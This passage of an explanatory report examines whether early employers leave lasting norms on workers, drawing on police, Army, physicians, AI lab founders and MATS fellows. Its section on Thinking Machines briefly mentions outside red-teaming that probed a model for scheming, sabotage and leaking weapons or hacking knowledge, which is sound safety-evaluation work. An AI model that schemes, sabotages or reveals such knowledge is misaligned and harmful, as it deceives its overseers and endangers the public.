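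Recruits took on only about 11% to 14% of the difference in use of force between their trainer and an average one. In the draft, the researchers suggest that choosing gentler trainers could reduce force long-term, because recruits can become trainers after about three years. But if those recruits passed on the same share, their own trainees would take on only 1% to 2% of the original difference. A police department with a lasting culture of force must be renewing it in some other way, perhaps through its choice of trainers. In Dallas, trainers as a group were somewhat more forceful than other officers.

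It is less clear how long the effect on an individual lasts. In the draft, it faded after about two and a half years, though the researchers could follow few recruits for longer. Northeastern University reports that in the published version it lasted until the end of the data. In both versions, the recruits had left their trainer but still worked for the Dallas police.

Holz, Rivera and Ba (2023), in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, studied a much briefer influence from early colleagues, using a lottery that decided which officers attended the police academy together. When an officer was injured on duty, former classmates became 7% more likely to use force, but only for about a week. Academy ties can evidently affect officers' behavior years later without having permanently changed them.

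Other research suggests trainers sometimes contradict what the department officially teaches. Getty, a criminologist quoted in The Marshall Project's *One Roadblock to Police Reform* (2020), describes the message to recruits as "I don't care what you learned in the academy". He found that young officers who drew complaints in their first two years were likely to have had trainers with histories of allegations. *How far from the tree does the apple fall?* (2016), which he wrote with colleagues, also used Dallas data and linked about a quarter of the variation in recruits' later complaints to their trainers. It did not test whether trainers with more complaints caused their recruits to get more. For *Socialization of Police Violence* (2025), Rizer did fieldwork in three American departments and concluded that the norms trainers pass on often differ from official policy. Interviews and observation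 can identify a norm more directly than records of force, but they cannot show what a recruit would have done under a different trainer.

If these accounts are right, two recruits who join the same department in the same month could learn different norms. All recruits study the same curriculum at the academy for at least 36 weeks, yet the trainer they have for a few weeks afterwards makes a measurable difference. A career history that lists only the employer would not show the trainer's influence.

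### Soldiers and students

The longest follow-up comes from the Army. People who score just above and just below the cutoff for an Army occupation are nearly the same, but only those above it can enter. *Path Dependence in the Labor Market* (Bruhn, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) compares such people at 35 cutoffs, using Army personnel records and more than two decades of tax data. Starting in a typical occupation raised the chance of working in the same or a closely related one by 19 percentage points, up to 20 years later.

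Selection can hardly explain this, because a difference of a point or two on a test is a very weak indicator of what someone wants from life. But most people on either side of a cutoff had the same employer. The Army's norms would have reached mechanics and dental hygienists alike, so any effect of those norms would largely cancel out of the comparison. The soldiers seem to have kept the trades they learned, and their later earnings also depended heavily on the average pay of the occupation that a cutoff pushed them into. That doesn't show that they kept the Army's norms, because a former mechanic can keep repairing trucks without keeping the Army's ideas about how to run a garage.

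Eesley and Wang's *Social Influence in Career Choice* describes an experiment in an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Students mentored by entrepreneurs were more likely to join an early-stage company later, but no more likely to found one. The effect was strongest among students whose parents were not entrepreneurs, perhaps because students with entrepreneur parents already had an example at home.

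The result is a useful warning because founders are best placed to establish norms in a new organization. The mentors may only have introduced students to companies that were hiring, without changing their outlook. All the students had chosen to take the class, so the experiment cannot show how a mentor would affect someone with no interest in business.

### Obstetricians from different residency programs

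Doctors' first posts are less random, but most doctors later change workplace, and insurers and hospitals record their later work. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes a study of 4,124 obstetricians from 107 residency programs, who handled 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. Asch and his colleagues ranked the programs by how often the graduates' patients had complications such as hemorrhage, infection and laceration. After adjustment for differences among the patients and doctors, 10.3% of women whose doctors came from the top fifth of programs had a major complication, against 13.6% for the bottom fifth, a difference of about one in every 30 deliveries.

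Some gap was inevitable, because the researchers sorted the programs by the same outcome they then compared. Chance differences among patients cannot explain much of it, since there were about 46,000 deliveries per program. If a program's graduates had few complications of one kind, they also tended to have few of the others. Differences among the hospitals where graduates went to work are harder to rule out as an explanation. If a program sends many of its graduates to well-run hospitals, the graduates' patients will do better whatever the program taught.

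The top programs may also have admitted better doctors. To test this, the researchers adjusted for scores on medical licensing examinations, which doctors usually take near the start of residency. They had complete scores for 74% of the doctors, and the rankings hardly changed, so the gap probably doesn't just reflect how much medicine the doctors knew on arrival. The programs could still have selected for steady hands, calm or conscientiousness, which an interviewer may notice but a written test measures poorly. Asch acknowledges that the scores may not capture clinical ability, but points out that a patient choosing a doctor has no reason to care whether the program trained good doctors or merely recruited them.

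Kissel and Roy (2025), in *The Role of Physician Training in Racial Disparities in Maternal Healthcare*, compared obstetricians who worked in the same hospital, using 2.9 million births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Labor starts unpredictably and doctors usually settle their shifts at least a month ahead, so chance largely determines which doctor a woman gets. The doctors' residency programs made only a small difference to complications and to how often they performed cesareans.

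The cesarean result is more relevant here because deciding when to stop waiting and operate depends partly on what a doctor considers normal, whereas avoiding a hemorrhage is mostly a matter of skill. Residency programs differ widely in how readily they perform cesareans, but graduates apparently carried little of that difference into their later practice.

Kissel and Roy did not correct for selection into residency programs, so their estimates combine the effects of training and admissions. Because the combined effect is small, both must be small unless they offset each other. However, comparing doctors within a hospital would hide part of an imprint if hospitals hire doctors with similar styles. It would also miss an imprint that had faded as colleagues grew more alike, and the doctors in the study were up to thirty years past residency.

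Kissel and Roy also tested whether training among more Black patients makes doctors treat patients more equally. Doctors departed from the usual choice between a vaginal delivery and a cesarean more often for Black patients than for white ones. This gap was almost as large among doctors who had trained in areas with a larger Black population. The measure is crude because it uses the population around the training hospital instead of the patients the doctor saw. Still, the result does not support the hope that exposure during training is enough to change later conduct.

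### Doctors who move to another region

A doctor's spending on patients is another sign of norms, because it depends partly on how much testing and treatment the doctor thinks appropriate. In *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures*, Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014) asked whether residency leaves an imprint on spending. They grouped American regions by whether their spending was low, average or high, and examined 2,851 primary care doctors who had finished residency between 1992 and 2010. The spending figures came from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people.

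Immediately after residency, doctors who trained in higher-spending regions spent 29% more than those who trained in lower-spending ones, according to Medical Xpress' *Doctors trained in higher expenditure regions spend more* (2014). Even among doctors practicing in high-spending regions, those who had trained in such a region spent $1,926 more per patient a year than those who had trained in a low-spending one, according to AJMC's *Residency Has Lasting Effect on Spending Habits of Doctors*. But the difference had disappeared among doctors with 16 years of practice, according to The Hospitalist (2015).

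All the spending figures come from 2011, so the study compared recent graduates with older doctors and did not follow the same people over time. The pattern could reflect an imprint that slowly fades, or doctors who trained in the early 1990s may never have differed much. The doctors had also chosen where to train and where to work, and The Hospitalist notes that the study does not establish cause and effect.

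Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed 19,945 cardiologists who treated heart attacks between 1998 and 2012, of whom 3,089 moved to another region. Cardiologists in some regions favor an aggressive approach, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries within two days to look for blockages, while those in other regions prefer to start with drugs and wait. Molitor compared how often each cardiologist who moved used the early procedure before and after the move.

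On average, the cardiologists closed about two-thirds of the gap between their old region's rate and their new one's. If a cardiologist moved from a region where 40% of patients had the procedure to one where 50% did, his own rate would rise by nearly 7 percentage points. The cardiologists made this change within the first year and didn't change further over the next seven. Molitor puts the final estimate at 60% to 80% of the gap.

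Selection does not seem to explain this. Before they moved, cardiologists bound for aggressive regions treated patients much like colleagues from the same region who were moving elsewhere. Equipment is not the main reason either, because the results were similar when Molitor included only hospitals that could perform the procedure.

Cardiologists who had come from more aggressive regions still used the procedure more than their colleagues in the same hospital. Their rate was about 1.7 percentage points higher for every 10 points by which their old region's rate exceeded the current one's. This is a cautious estimate of how much of their old habits they kept, and the two-thirds figure implies a little over 3 points.

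Cardiologists who moved later in their careers adapted about as much as those who moved early. This fits less well with the idea that the first years of work matter most than with Tilcsik's version of the theory, in which any big change of role can make a person open to influence again. But the speed of the change suggests that many cardiologists were responding to their new surroundings, such as the hospital's routines and the colleagues on duty, and had not necessarily changed their minds about what was best. Following cardiologists who later moved back would help to show whether their views had changed. If they returned to their old style at once, they had probably only been following local practice.

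### How much survives a change of workplace

Chen and colleagues found a lasting effect of training, while Molitor found that doctors quickly adopt local practice. These findings can both be true because regions differ so much that a doctor can adopt most of the local practice and still differ noticeably from her new colleagues. In 2012, Medicare spent $13,596 per person in Miami and $7,998 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for prices and for patients' age, sex and race. A doctor who trained in Miami, moved to Minneapolis and immediately closed two-thirds of that gap would still spend about $9,860 per patient. That is 23% more than the local doctors, not far from the 29% difference that Chen and colleagues found right after residency. The example is only a rough guide, since the two-thirds figure comes from one heart procedure and the spending gap between these two cities is unusually large.

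The timing is harder to reconcile, because Molitor's cardiologists stopped adapting after a year, whereas the difference in spending apparently took 16 years to disappear. The nature of the work may partly explain this. A cardiologist treating an emergency depends on a hospital team from the first day, while a primary care doctor sees most patients alone and may have fewer chances to notice what colleagues would do. Alternatively, the difference may only seem to fade slowly because the comparison is between different generations of doctors.

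A new workplace may also change what doctors think is right. In *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020) studied 2,714 specialists in internal medicine who had moved to another region after residency. The doctors took a certification exam in 2002 and another about a decade later. On some questions, the correct answer was the least intensive treatment offered. Among doctors with the same initial score on these questions, those who had moved to regions where medical practice was most intensive later scored 0.22 standard deviations lower than those who had moved to regions where it was least intensive.

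The doctors took the exam away from colleagues and hospital routines, so this is some evidence that their own judgment had changed. The change resembles the imprint a first employer is thought to leave, except that it came from a later workplace. But the gap was small, at less than half a question out of an average of 16 conservative questions per exam. Scores on the whole exam showed a gap of about the same size, so the doctors in intensive regions may have lost some general knowledge, or weaker doctors may have been more likely to move there. Doctors who had stayed where they trained showed no such pattern on the conservative questions.

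Some habits seem to survive a move better than others. Cardiologists who moved to less aggressive hospitals kept more of their old style than those who moved to more aggressive ones. Perhaps it is easier to adopt a practice that everyone around you uses than to give up one you believe has saved patients. If this is true of other work, people who leave a demanding employer might keep its extra precautions longer than people who leave a lax employer keep its shortcuts.

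All these doctors joined workplaces with established practices. Former colleagues who start an organization together would instead be working with people who behave as they did at the old firm. The workplace influence that made most cardiologists conform would then help preserve the old norms, at least until the new organization had hired many people from elsewhere.

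## Founders who left one AI lab to start another

Several leading AI labs began when groups of colleagues left an older lab together. Such groups have no existing local practices to conform to, so AI labs are a promising place to look for inherited norms. However, the labs are young, and most of their founders were already senior when they left.

### The main lines of descent

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, mapped the careers of about 60 leading figures in AI across about 40 organizations. More of the moves began or ended at OpenAI than anywhere else, and OpenAI had recruited heavily from Google Brain, a research group at Google. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain to co-found OpenAI and later became its chief scientist. Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain for nine months before joining OpenAI in July 2016.

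Between December 2020 and February 2021, Amodei, by then vice president of research, left OpenAI with a group of senior colleagues and founded Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan name eight founders, who they say left because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. The founders included Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety and policy, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 model.

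In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Ilya Sutskever had voted to remove him but then signed a letter supporting his return. In 2024 Sutskever left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September and started Thinking Machines Lab. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had led the later stages of training for OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Another, Lilian Weng, had been vice president of research and safety.

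Elon Musk's xAI is less directly descended from an earlier lab. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. His co-founders at xAI included Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and Kyle Kosic, an OpenAI engineer who returned to OpenAI a year later.

Former staff of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, have also founded labs. One of the three founders of the French lab Mistral came from DeepMind, and the other two from Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to found Reflection AI. David Silver, a pioneer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to launch Ineffable Intelligence in London. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start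 Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls the newest labs "neolabs" and also lists Sakana AI, Recursive Superintelligence, Core Automation and Adaption Labs.

Tracing these lines of descent takes as much judgment for AI labs as it did for chip makers. British company records show that a Canadian entrepreneur, Geordie Rose, set up Ineffable in November 2025, and that Silver became a director only in January 2026. According to the company, Silver does not regard Rose as a co-founder. But as of September 2026, six recent arrivals had that title, including four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. A family tree based on the official records would name Rose as the founder and omit the link to DeepMind.

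Thinking Machines' chief scientist, John Schulman, is also hard to classify. He co-founded OpenAI and stayed for nearly nine years, but Murati hired him from Anthropic, where he had spent only five months, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI alumni startups take shape*. Klepper's rule for chip makers, which counts a founder's most recent employer, would link him to Anthropic.

### Which of OpenAI's norms the founders kept

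The verdicts below are relative to OpenAI's practice when each group left.

| | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Mostly kept: general AI, with more stress on reliability | Changed: safe superintelligence before any product | Changed: AI that people can understand and customize |
| Legal form | Changed: public benefit corporation | Unclear | Changed: public benefit corporation |
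| Publishing | Kept: research papers, but not the models themselves | Rejected: almost nothing about its work | Changed: research papers and some models |
| Safety commitments | Changed: the founders left over safety | Changed: perhaps no release before a breakthrough in safety | Mostly kept: outside testing before release |
| Betting on scale | Kept | Unclear | Kept |
| Speed to market | Kept: joined the race to sell products | Rejected | Kept, and faster |

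Anthropic's bet on scale is the clearest case of a norm that founders kept. While at OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, did pioneering work on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power and size. Fletcher and Khan point out that the same analysis then guided the development of models at both companies. But Kaplan did much of the research that justified the belief in scale, so he did not learn it from OpenAI as a new graduate might have.

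The same is true of Anthropic's decision to keep its models closed. In 2020 OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 only through its own servers and did not release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. OpenAI argued that this let it respond to misuse, whereas it could not take back weights once they were public. Anthropic has done the same with its Claude models. But Anthropic's founders held senior positions at OpenAI in 2020, and Brown had led the GPT-3 paper. They may have shaped OpenAI's norms more than OpenAI shaped theirs, much as Noyce and Moore ran Intel the way they had run Fairchild.

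Thinking Machines Lab comes closest to openly rejecting a norm of its parent lab. In its founding statement, the company complains that knowledge of how to train advanced AI is "concentrated within the top research labs", which limits public debate and people's ability to use AI well, and says that "science is better when shared". The statement does not name OpenAI, but most of the company's founders had just left it. In July 2026 the company released the weights of its first model, Inkling.

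However, the founders seem to have changed OpenAI's default for releasing models more than its reasoning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests that Murati may decide case by case, releasing models openly only when the risks are manageable. When the company launched Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, it kept the weights closed at first and planned to release them after outside safety tests, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. OpenAI had likewise cited misuse as a reason to withhold GPT-3's weights.

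Thinking Machines' openness may also have come from another employer. Its staff had worked on Mistral's open models and on PyTorch, the free software that many researchers use to build AI. Soumith Chintala, who created PyTorch, came from Meta and is now the company's chief technology officer. Openness could also be good business, since a late entrant has to give customers a reason to switch. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, so the two companies now differ less in openness than they did when Murati left OpenAI.

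Thinking Machines Lab's safety testing looks more like OpenAI's. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how four outside organizations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's "model spec", Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to get the model to reveal dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Schulman and Weng could have brought these practices with them, but the documents are public, so any new lab could have copied the practices.

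SSI departs furthest from OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that SSI had revealed almost nothing about its work by January 2026 and had not released a model. Sutskever had said that it might release nothing until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. This is his stated reason for breaking with OpenAI's practice, and it fits his vote against Altman. But a lab with nothing ready to sell would look much the same from outside, so his explanation can't really be tested until SSI has a model that customers would pay for.

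### Legal form, speed and the older DeepMind

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. OpenAI adopted this form only in October 2025, after the other two companies had. When their founders left OpenAI, its business was a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. Comparing the companies' current legal forms could therefore wrongly suggest that the founders took the idea from OpenAI.

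Discovery Loop has the same legal form, although its founders came from Google. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports Dean's explanation that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. Dean keeps some ties to his old employer, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor and will supply computing power. The legal form has evidently become popular with AI founders from different labs, so a company's use of it is weak evidence of which lab its founders came from.

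Speed is also hard to interpret. OpenAI took about five years to ship a product and earn money, Anthropic took about three, and Thinking Machines says it took about nine months, according to The Next Web (2026). The nine-month figure fits Tinker, a service for customizing other companies' open models, better than it fits Inkling. Tinker came out about eight months after Murati announced the company, and Inkling about seventeen. The later labs could have been faster without being in more of a hurry. Thinking Machines already knew that people would pay for language models, which OpenAI had to find out for itself, and it used open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to help start Inkling's training.

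How closely Ineffable follows DeepMind's norms depends on which period of DeepMind's history one compares it with. The company wants to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Silver used this method at DeepMind for AlphaGo and for AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, and three of his co-founders worked on AlphaStar with him. Since then, DeepMind has organized more tightly around Gemini, its commercial language model. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025, DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers.

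Ineffable has rejected DeepMind's 2026 priorities but kept those of 2019, as Durant kept Buick's small-car project alive at Chevrolet. But reinforcement learning is mainly Silver's own expertise, so he might have founded much the same company if he had spent those 13 years at a university instead of at DeepMind.

### Senior founders and a common market

Most of these founders are poor test cases for career imprinting, because OpenAI was not a formative first job for them. Fletcher and Khan write that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years, although by the report's own dates Dario Amodei stayed for almost four and a half. Even that is short compared with Silver's time at DeepMind. Tilcsik's version of the theory would still allow for some influence if joining OpenAI was a big enough change of role. However, they arrived with strong views and soon had the power to act on them.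 People who joined OpenAI straight from university and later founded labs would be a better test.

Market pressure could also produce the same norms without founders carrying them over from a former employer. Every lab that trains large models needs expensive chips, mostly from Nvidia, and investors willing to pay for them. Thinking Machines, for example, made a deal with Nvidia in March 2026 for a gigawatt of computing capacity. Having raised billions, its founders would find it hard to stay small even if they had not brought a belief in scaling from their previous jobs.

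Chinese labs offer a rough comparison. Kahn and Goldman note that DeepSeek and Moonshot have built competitive models but do not compete with the American labs for staff. If these labs also bet on large models without any founders from OpenAI, inheritance is not needed to explain the bet. They also regularly release their weights, which shows that competition does not force every lab to keep its models closed. Norms that differ between labs in the same market are therefore more useful evidence of inheritance than norms they all share.

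Fletcher and Khan find no sign at xAI of the systematic safety research typical of labs whose founders had deeper roots in OpenAI or Google Brain. One would expect this difference if those older labs passed on a research culture. But xAI also has an unusually dominant owner, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, and his own priorities explain the difference at least as well. With so few labs to compare, one person's influence can account for a difference between whole groups of them.

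### What data on staff movement show

Founders are a tiny minority of the people who change labs. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, had already described the talent war between labs as one-sided.

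Zeki also compared arrivals with departures. DeepMind hired about twelve people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 for every one who left, and OpenAI 5.7. These ratios are a weaker measure of loyalty than they seem, because they depend heavily on growth. If two companies with 100 staff each lose ten people a year, and one hires 220 while the other hires 20, their ratios are 22 and 2 even though their staff are equally likely to leave. *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, as saying in June 2026 that his lab had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench", which could well be true even if the lab was losing ground.

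Zeki excluded managers and executives, so its figures are less useful for studying norms. They count engineers who take their skills from one lab to another, such as from DeepMind to Anthropic, but mostly omit the few people who can change how a lab works.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) uses much more data, a database of about 535 million employment records, to trace moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. It omits the most important labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they are private. It also treats subsidiaries as part of their parent company, so a move from Google Brain to DeepMind would not count as a change of employer.

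Li and colleagues found that AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of companies received 56% of the AI staff who changed employers in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet the leading companies changed often. The researchers scored companies higher if they hired from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core of the network. In the United States, 73% of the companies in the core for AI staff stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91% for other staff. If this pattern also holds for private labs, OpenAI may not stay at the center of the family tree for long.

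Among companies with similar workforces and finances, those with a score one standard deviation higher also had market valuations about 2% higher the following year. Li and colleagues suggest that recruits from well-connected employers may bring useful knowledge, but also that a company with good prospects may attract both staff and investors. The same problem of reputation made Baxter's record hard to interpret. The data don't show whether the recruits worked differently from their new colleagues.

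Fletcher and Khan claim that staff interested in safety research consistently leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded staff stay or return. They conclude that this concentrates safety research outside the largest lab.

Fletcher and Khan base the claim on the careers of well-known people. Besides the founders of Anthropic and SSI, their best example is Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI. Leike left in May 2024, said publicly that safety had not kept pace with products, and joined Anthropic. These cases are real, but Fletcher and Khan give no counts to support the pattern and no rule for deciding who is safety-minded.

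The lack of a rule matters because many people could fit either description. Zoph and Metz worked on the stage of training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, which Fletcher and Khan themselves associate with alignment. Zoph and Metz left OpenAI for a new venture, like the safety-minded staff, and then returned, like the commercially minded ones. If a researcher infers people's beliefs from where they went, the pattern is bound to appear.

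Examples also cannot show whether safety researchers are more likely than others to choose Anthropic. In Zeki's data, a quarter of all the people who left DeepMind went there, whatever they worked on. Suppose that 20 safety researchers and 200 other staff left a lab, and that 10 of the safety researchers and 50 of the others joined Anthropic. Safety researchers would have chosen Anthropic at twice the rate of the others, but five out of six of its recruits from that lab would have come from other fields. To test the claim, researchers would need to classify all staff, including those who stayed, by the work they did at the lab, without knowing where any of them went.

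The claim is still plausible, since several of the people who left said safety was their reason. But it describes a few dozen prominent careers and doesn't measure how AI staff behave in general.

### The return from Thinking Machines to OpenAI

Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, but many of its founding staff soon left. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta late that year. On January 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, were returning. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports five departures within a week, four of them to OpenAI. By then, three of the six co-founders had left.

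The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told staff that Thinking Machines had fired him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote to her staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him two days later. Simo also said that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him and had been arranging the hires for several weeks.

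A career imprint could explain part of this. Kahn and Goldman suggest that people used to the rapid releases of an established lab may have become frustrated at a start-up with only one product and no clear plan for the next. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff confirmed some frustration about product direction. At OpenAI, Zoph was to report to Simo instead of the head of research, which may mean that he wanted to work on products. If so, the founders still expected OpenAI's pace but had not managed to recreate it, a little like the insurance adjusters whose old habits did not suit their new employer.

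Money is a simpler explanation. The same former researcher said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that the problems with product direction had recently eased. The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider, reports that some founding staff received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and that about 13 members of the founding team, roughly a third, have left. Others joined companies where they were unlikely to have been looking for OpenAI's norms. Devendra Chaplot, for example, joined xAI in March, according to The Next Web (2026). Daniel Gross, a co-founder of SSI, also left for Meta.

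Established labs could also offer more computing power, and shares that staff could probably sell sooner. The former researcher suspected that Simo wanted to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. All of these explanations could be true even if the returning staff did not prefer the way OpenAI worked.

PayPal's former staff depended on one another for funding, but in 2026 the founders of an AI lab could get more money by splitting up than PayPal's founders got by selling their company. A group that breaks up after fifteen months has had little time to establish norms in its new organization, whatever its members learned at their old one.

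By July 2026, Thinking Machines again had around 200 staff, and it released Inkling with open weights six months after the departures. Murati and Schulman, both from OpenAI, were still in charge, alongside Chintala from Meta. The company's commitment to openness therefore survived the loss of half its co-founders. Murati still runs the company, so it is too early to know whether that commitment would survive her departure.

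## Where the staff of AI safety organizations went and what they took along

Most founders of AI labs were already senior when they joined the employer they later left. AI safety organizations, which work to prevent harm from advanced AI, take on more people near the start of their careers, when an employer should influence them more. The best figures on where people went next are for MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London.

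### What became of the MATS fellows

MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for twelve weeks, and most fellows then stay for another six to twelve months. By January 2026 it had trained 446 people. It reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organizations in the field. These percentages probably do not describe all 446, because *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an earlier announcement, gives the same figures only for alumni who finished before 2025.

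The program has since grown to 631 participants, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* puts the share of alumni in the field at 75%. Recent fellows have had less time to find jobs, so the 75% figure does not necessarily mean that people are leaving the field. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed up 36 fellows after about five months and found 61% working full-time on AI safety and another 22% doing some related work.

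Figures like these also depend on who responds to the survey. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 78% said they were working on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nearly two-fifths of that group were working without an employer.

About 85 alumni did not respond to the survey. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left the field have less reason to respond. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the share would be 57%. Public career profiles do not depend on replies and seem to give a share closer to MATS's own figure, though whoever reads them has to judge what counts as safety work.

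It can be difficult to judge whether a job counts as alignment or capabilities work. One of the alumni who told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful) described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Someone else in the same job could reasonably have chosen the alignment category.

MATS selects people who already want these careers, so even a perfect count would not show that the program caused them. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program and about 120 got offers. MATS asks applicants about their motivation in the first round. Of 218 MATS fellows with public career profiles, 33 had already completed another AI safety fellowship. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend.

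MATS could test for selection better than most employers can. Its mentors rank their applicants, so MATS knows who got the last offer in each ranking and who narrowly missed one. Each program should produce dozens of such pairs. Comparing their later careers would be a smaller version of the study of Army test cutoffs, although those who missed out might join a similar fellowship instead.

The alumni's own accounts of how MATS affected them are weaker evidence. Of the 123 respondents to a 2025 survey, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its influence.

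None of these answers concerns a change in how people think research ought to be done, so the survey provides almost no evidence about norms. In the 2024 survey, however, one respondent said the most valuable part had been quickly absorbing how experienced researchers saw the world, and another described learning about the field by osmosis. We would expect socialization to feel like this to a newcomer, but these descriptions come from only two people, and nobody had recorded their views beforehand.

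Contacts are easier to trace. Four of the alumni MATS features on its website had the same mentor, Evan Hubinger, who moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety organization, to Anthropic. Two of the four, Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein, now work at Anthropic too. The other two lead new research organizations, Jesse Hoogland at Timaeus and Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo Research. Apollo tested Thinking Machines' first model for scheming.

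Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust one another, and the program let them see each other's work before they committed to anything. Thiel gave much the same reason for staffing PayPal with friends. Hobbhahn's account is good evidence that MATS provided connections, but he does not say that it changed his idea of how to run an organization.

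### Careers from two early organizations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, in 2005. It closed in April 2024, after the philosophy faculty froze its hiring and then declined to renew its staff's contracts. In its closing statement, the institute said that AI labs, government agencies and nonprofits now work on topics that once had only a marginal place in a single philosophy department.

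Former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute probably spread its research topics, but the topics could also have spread without them. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes an early workshop at the institute that included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked elsewhere and became one of the best-known theorists of the dangers of superintelligent AI. The institute first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, so people who left early would have taken different interests with them than people who left a decade later.

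Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first three recruits, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Like the memories of Baxter's managers, it is more reliable about who worked where than about how working at the institute influenced them.

Jan Leike worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, then at DeepMind, and later at OpenAI, which he left for Anthropic in 2024. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, credits Leike with the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning an AI system just good enough to speed up safety research more than it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. The belief that safety researchers should aim for such a system is closer to a norm than a skill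 is, because it concerns how to do the work. But Kidd also says that most of the safety field's money and people now support this strategy, including at organizations where Leike never worked. Nothing suggests that Leike learned it at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Some groups moved together. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute and became independent in 2021. The same year Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities. In 2023 the team announced plans to become a separate organization, which is now called METR. METR's resemblance to ARC Evals is unsurprising, because the same people continued the same work under a new name.

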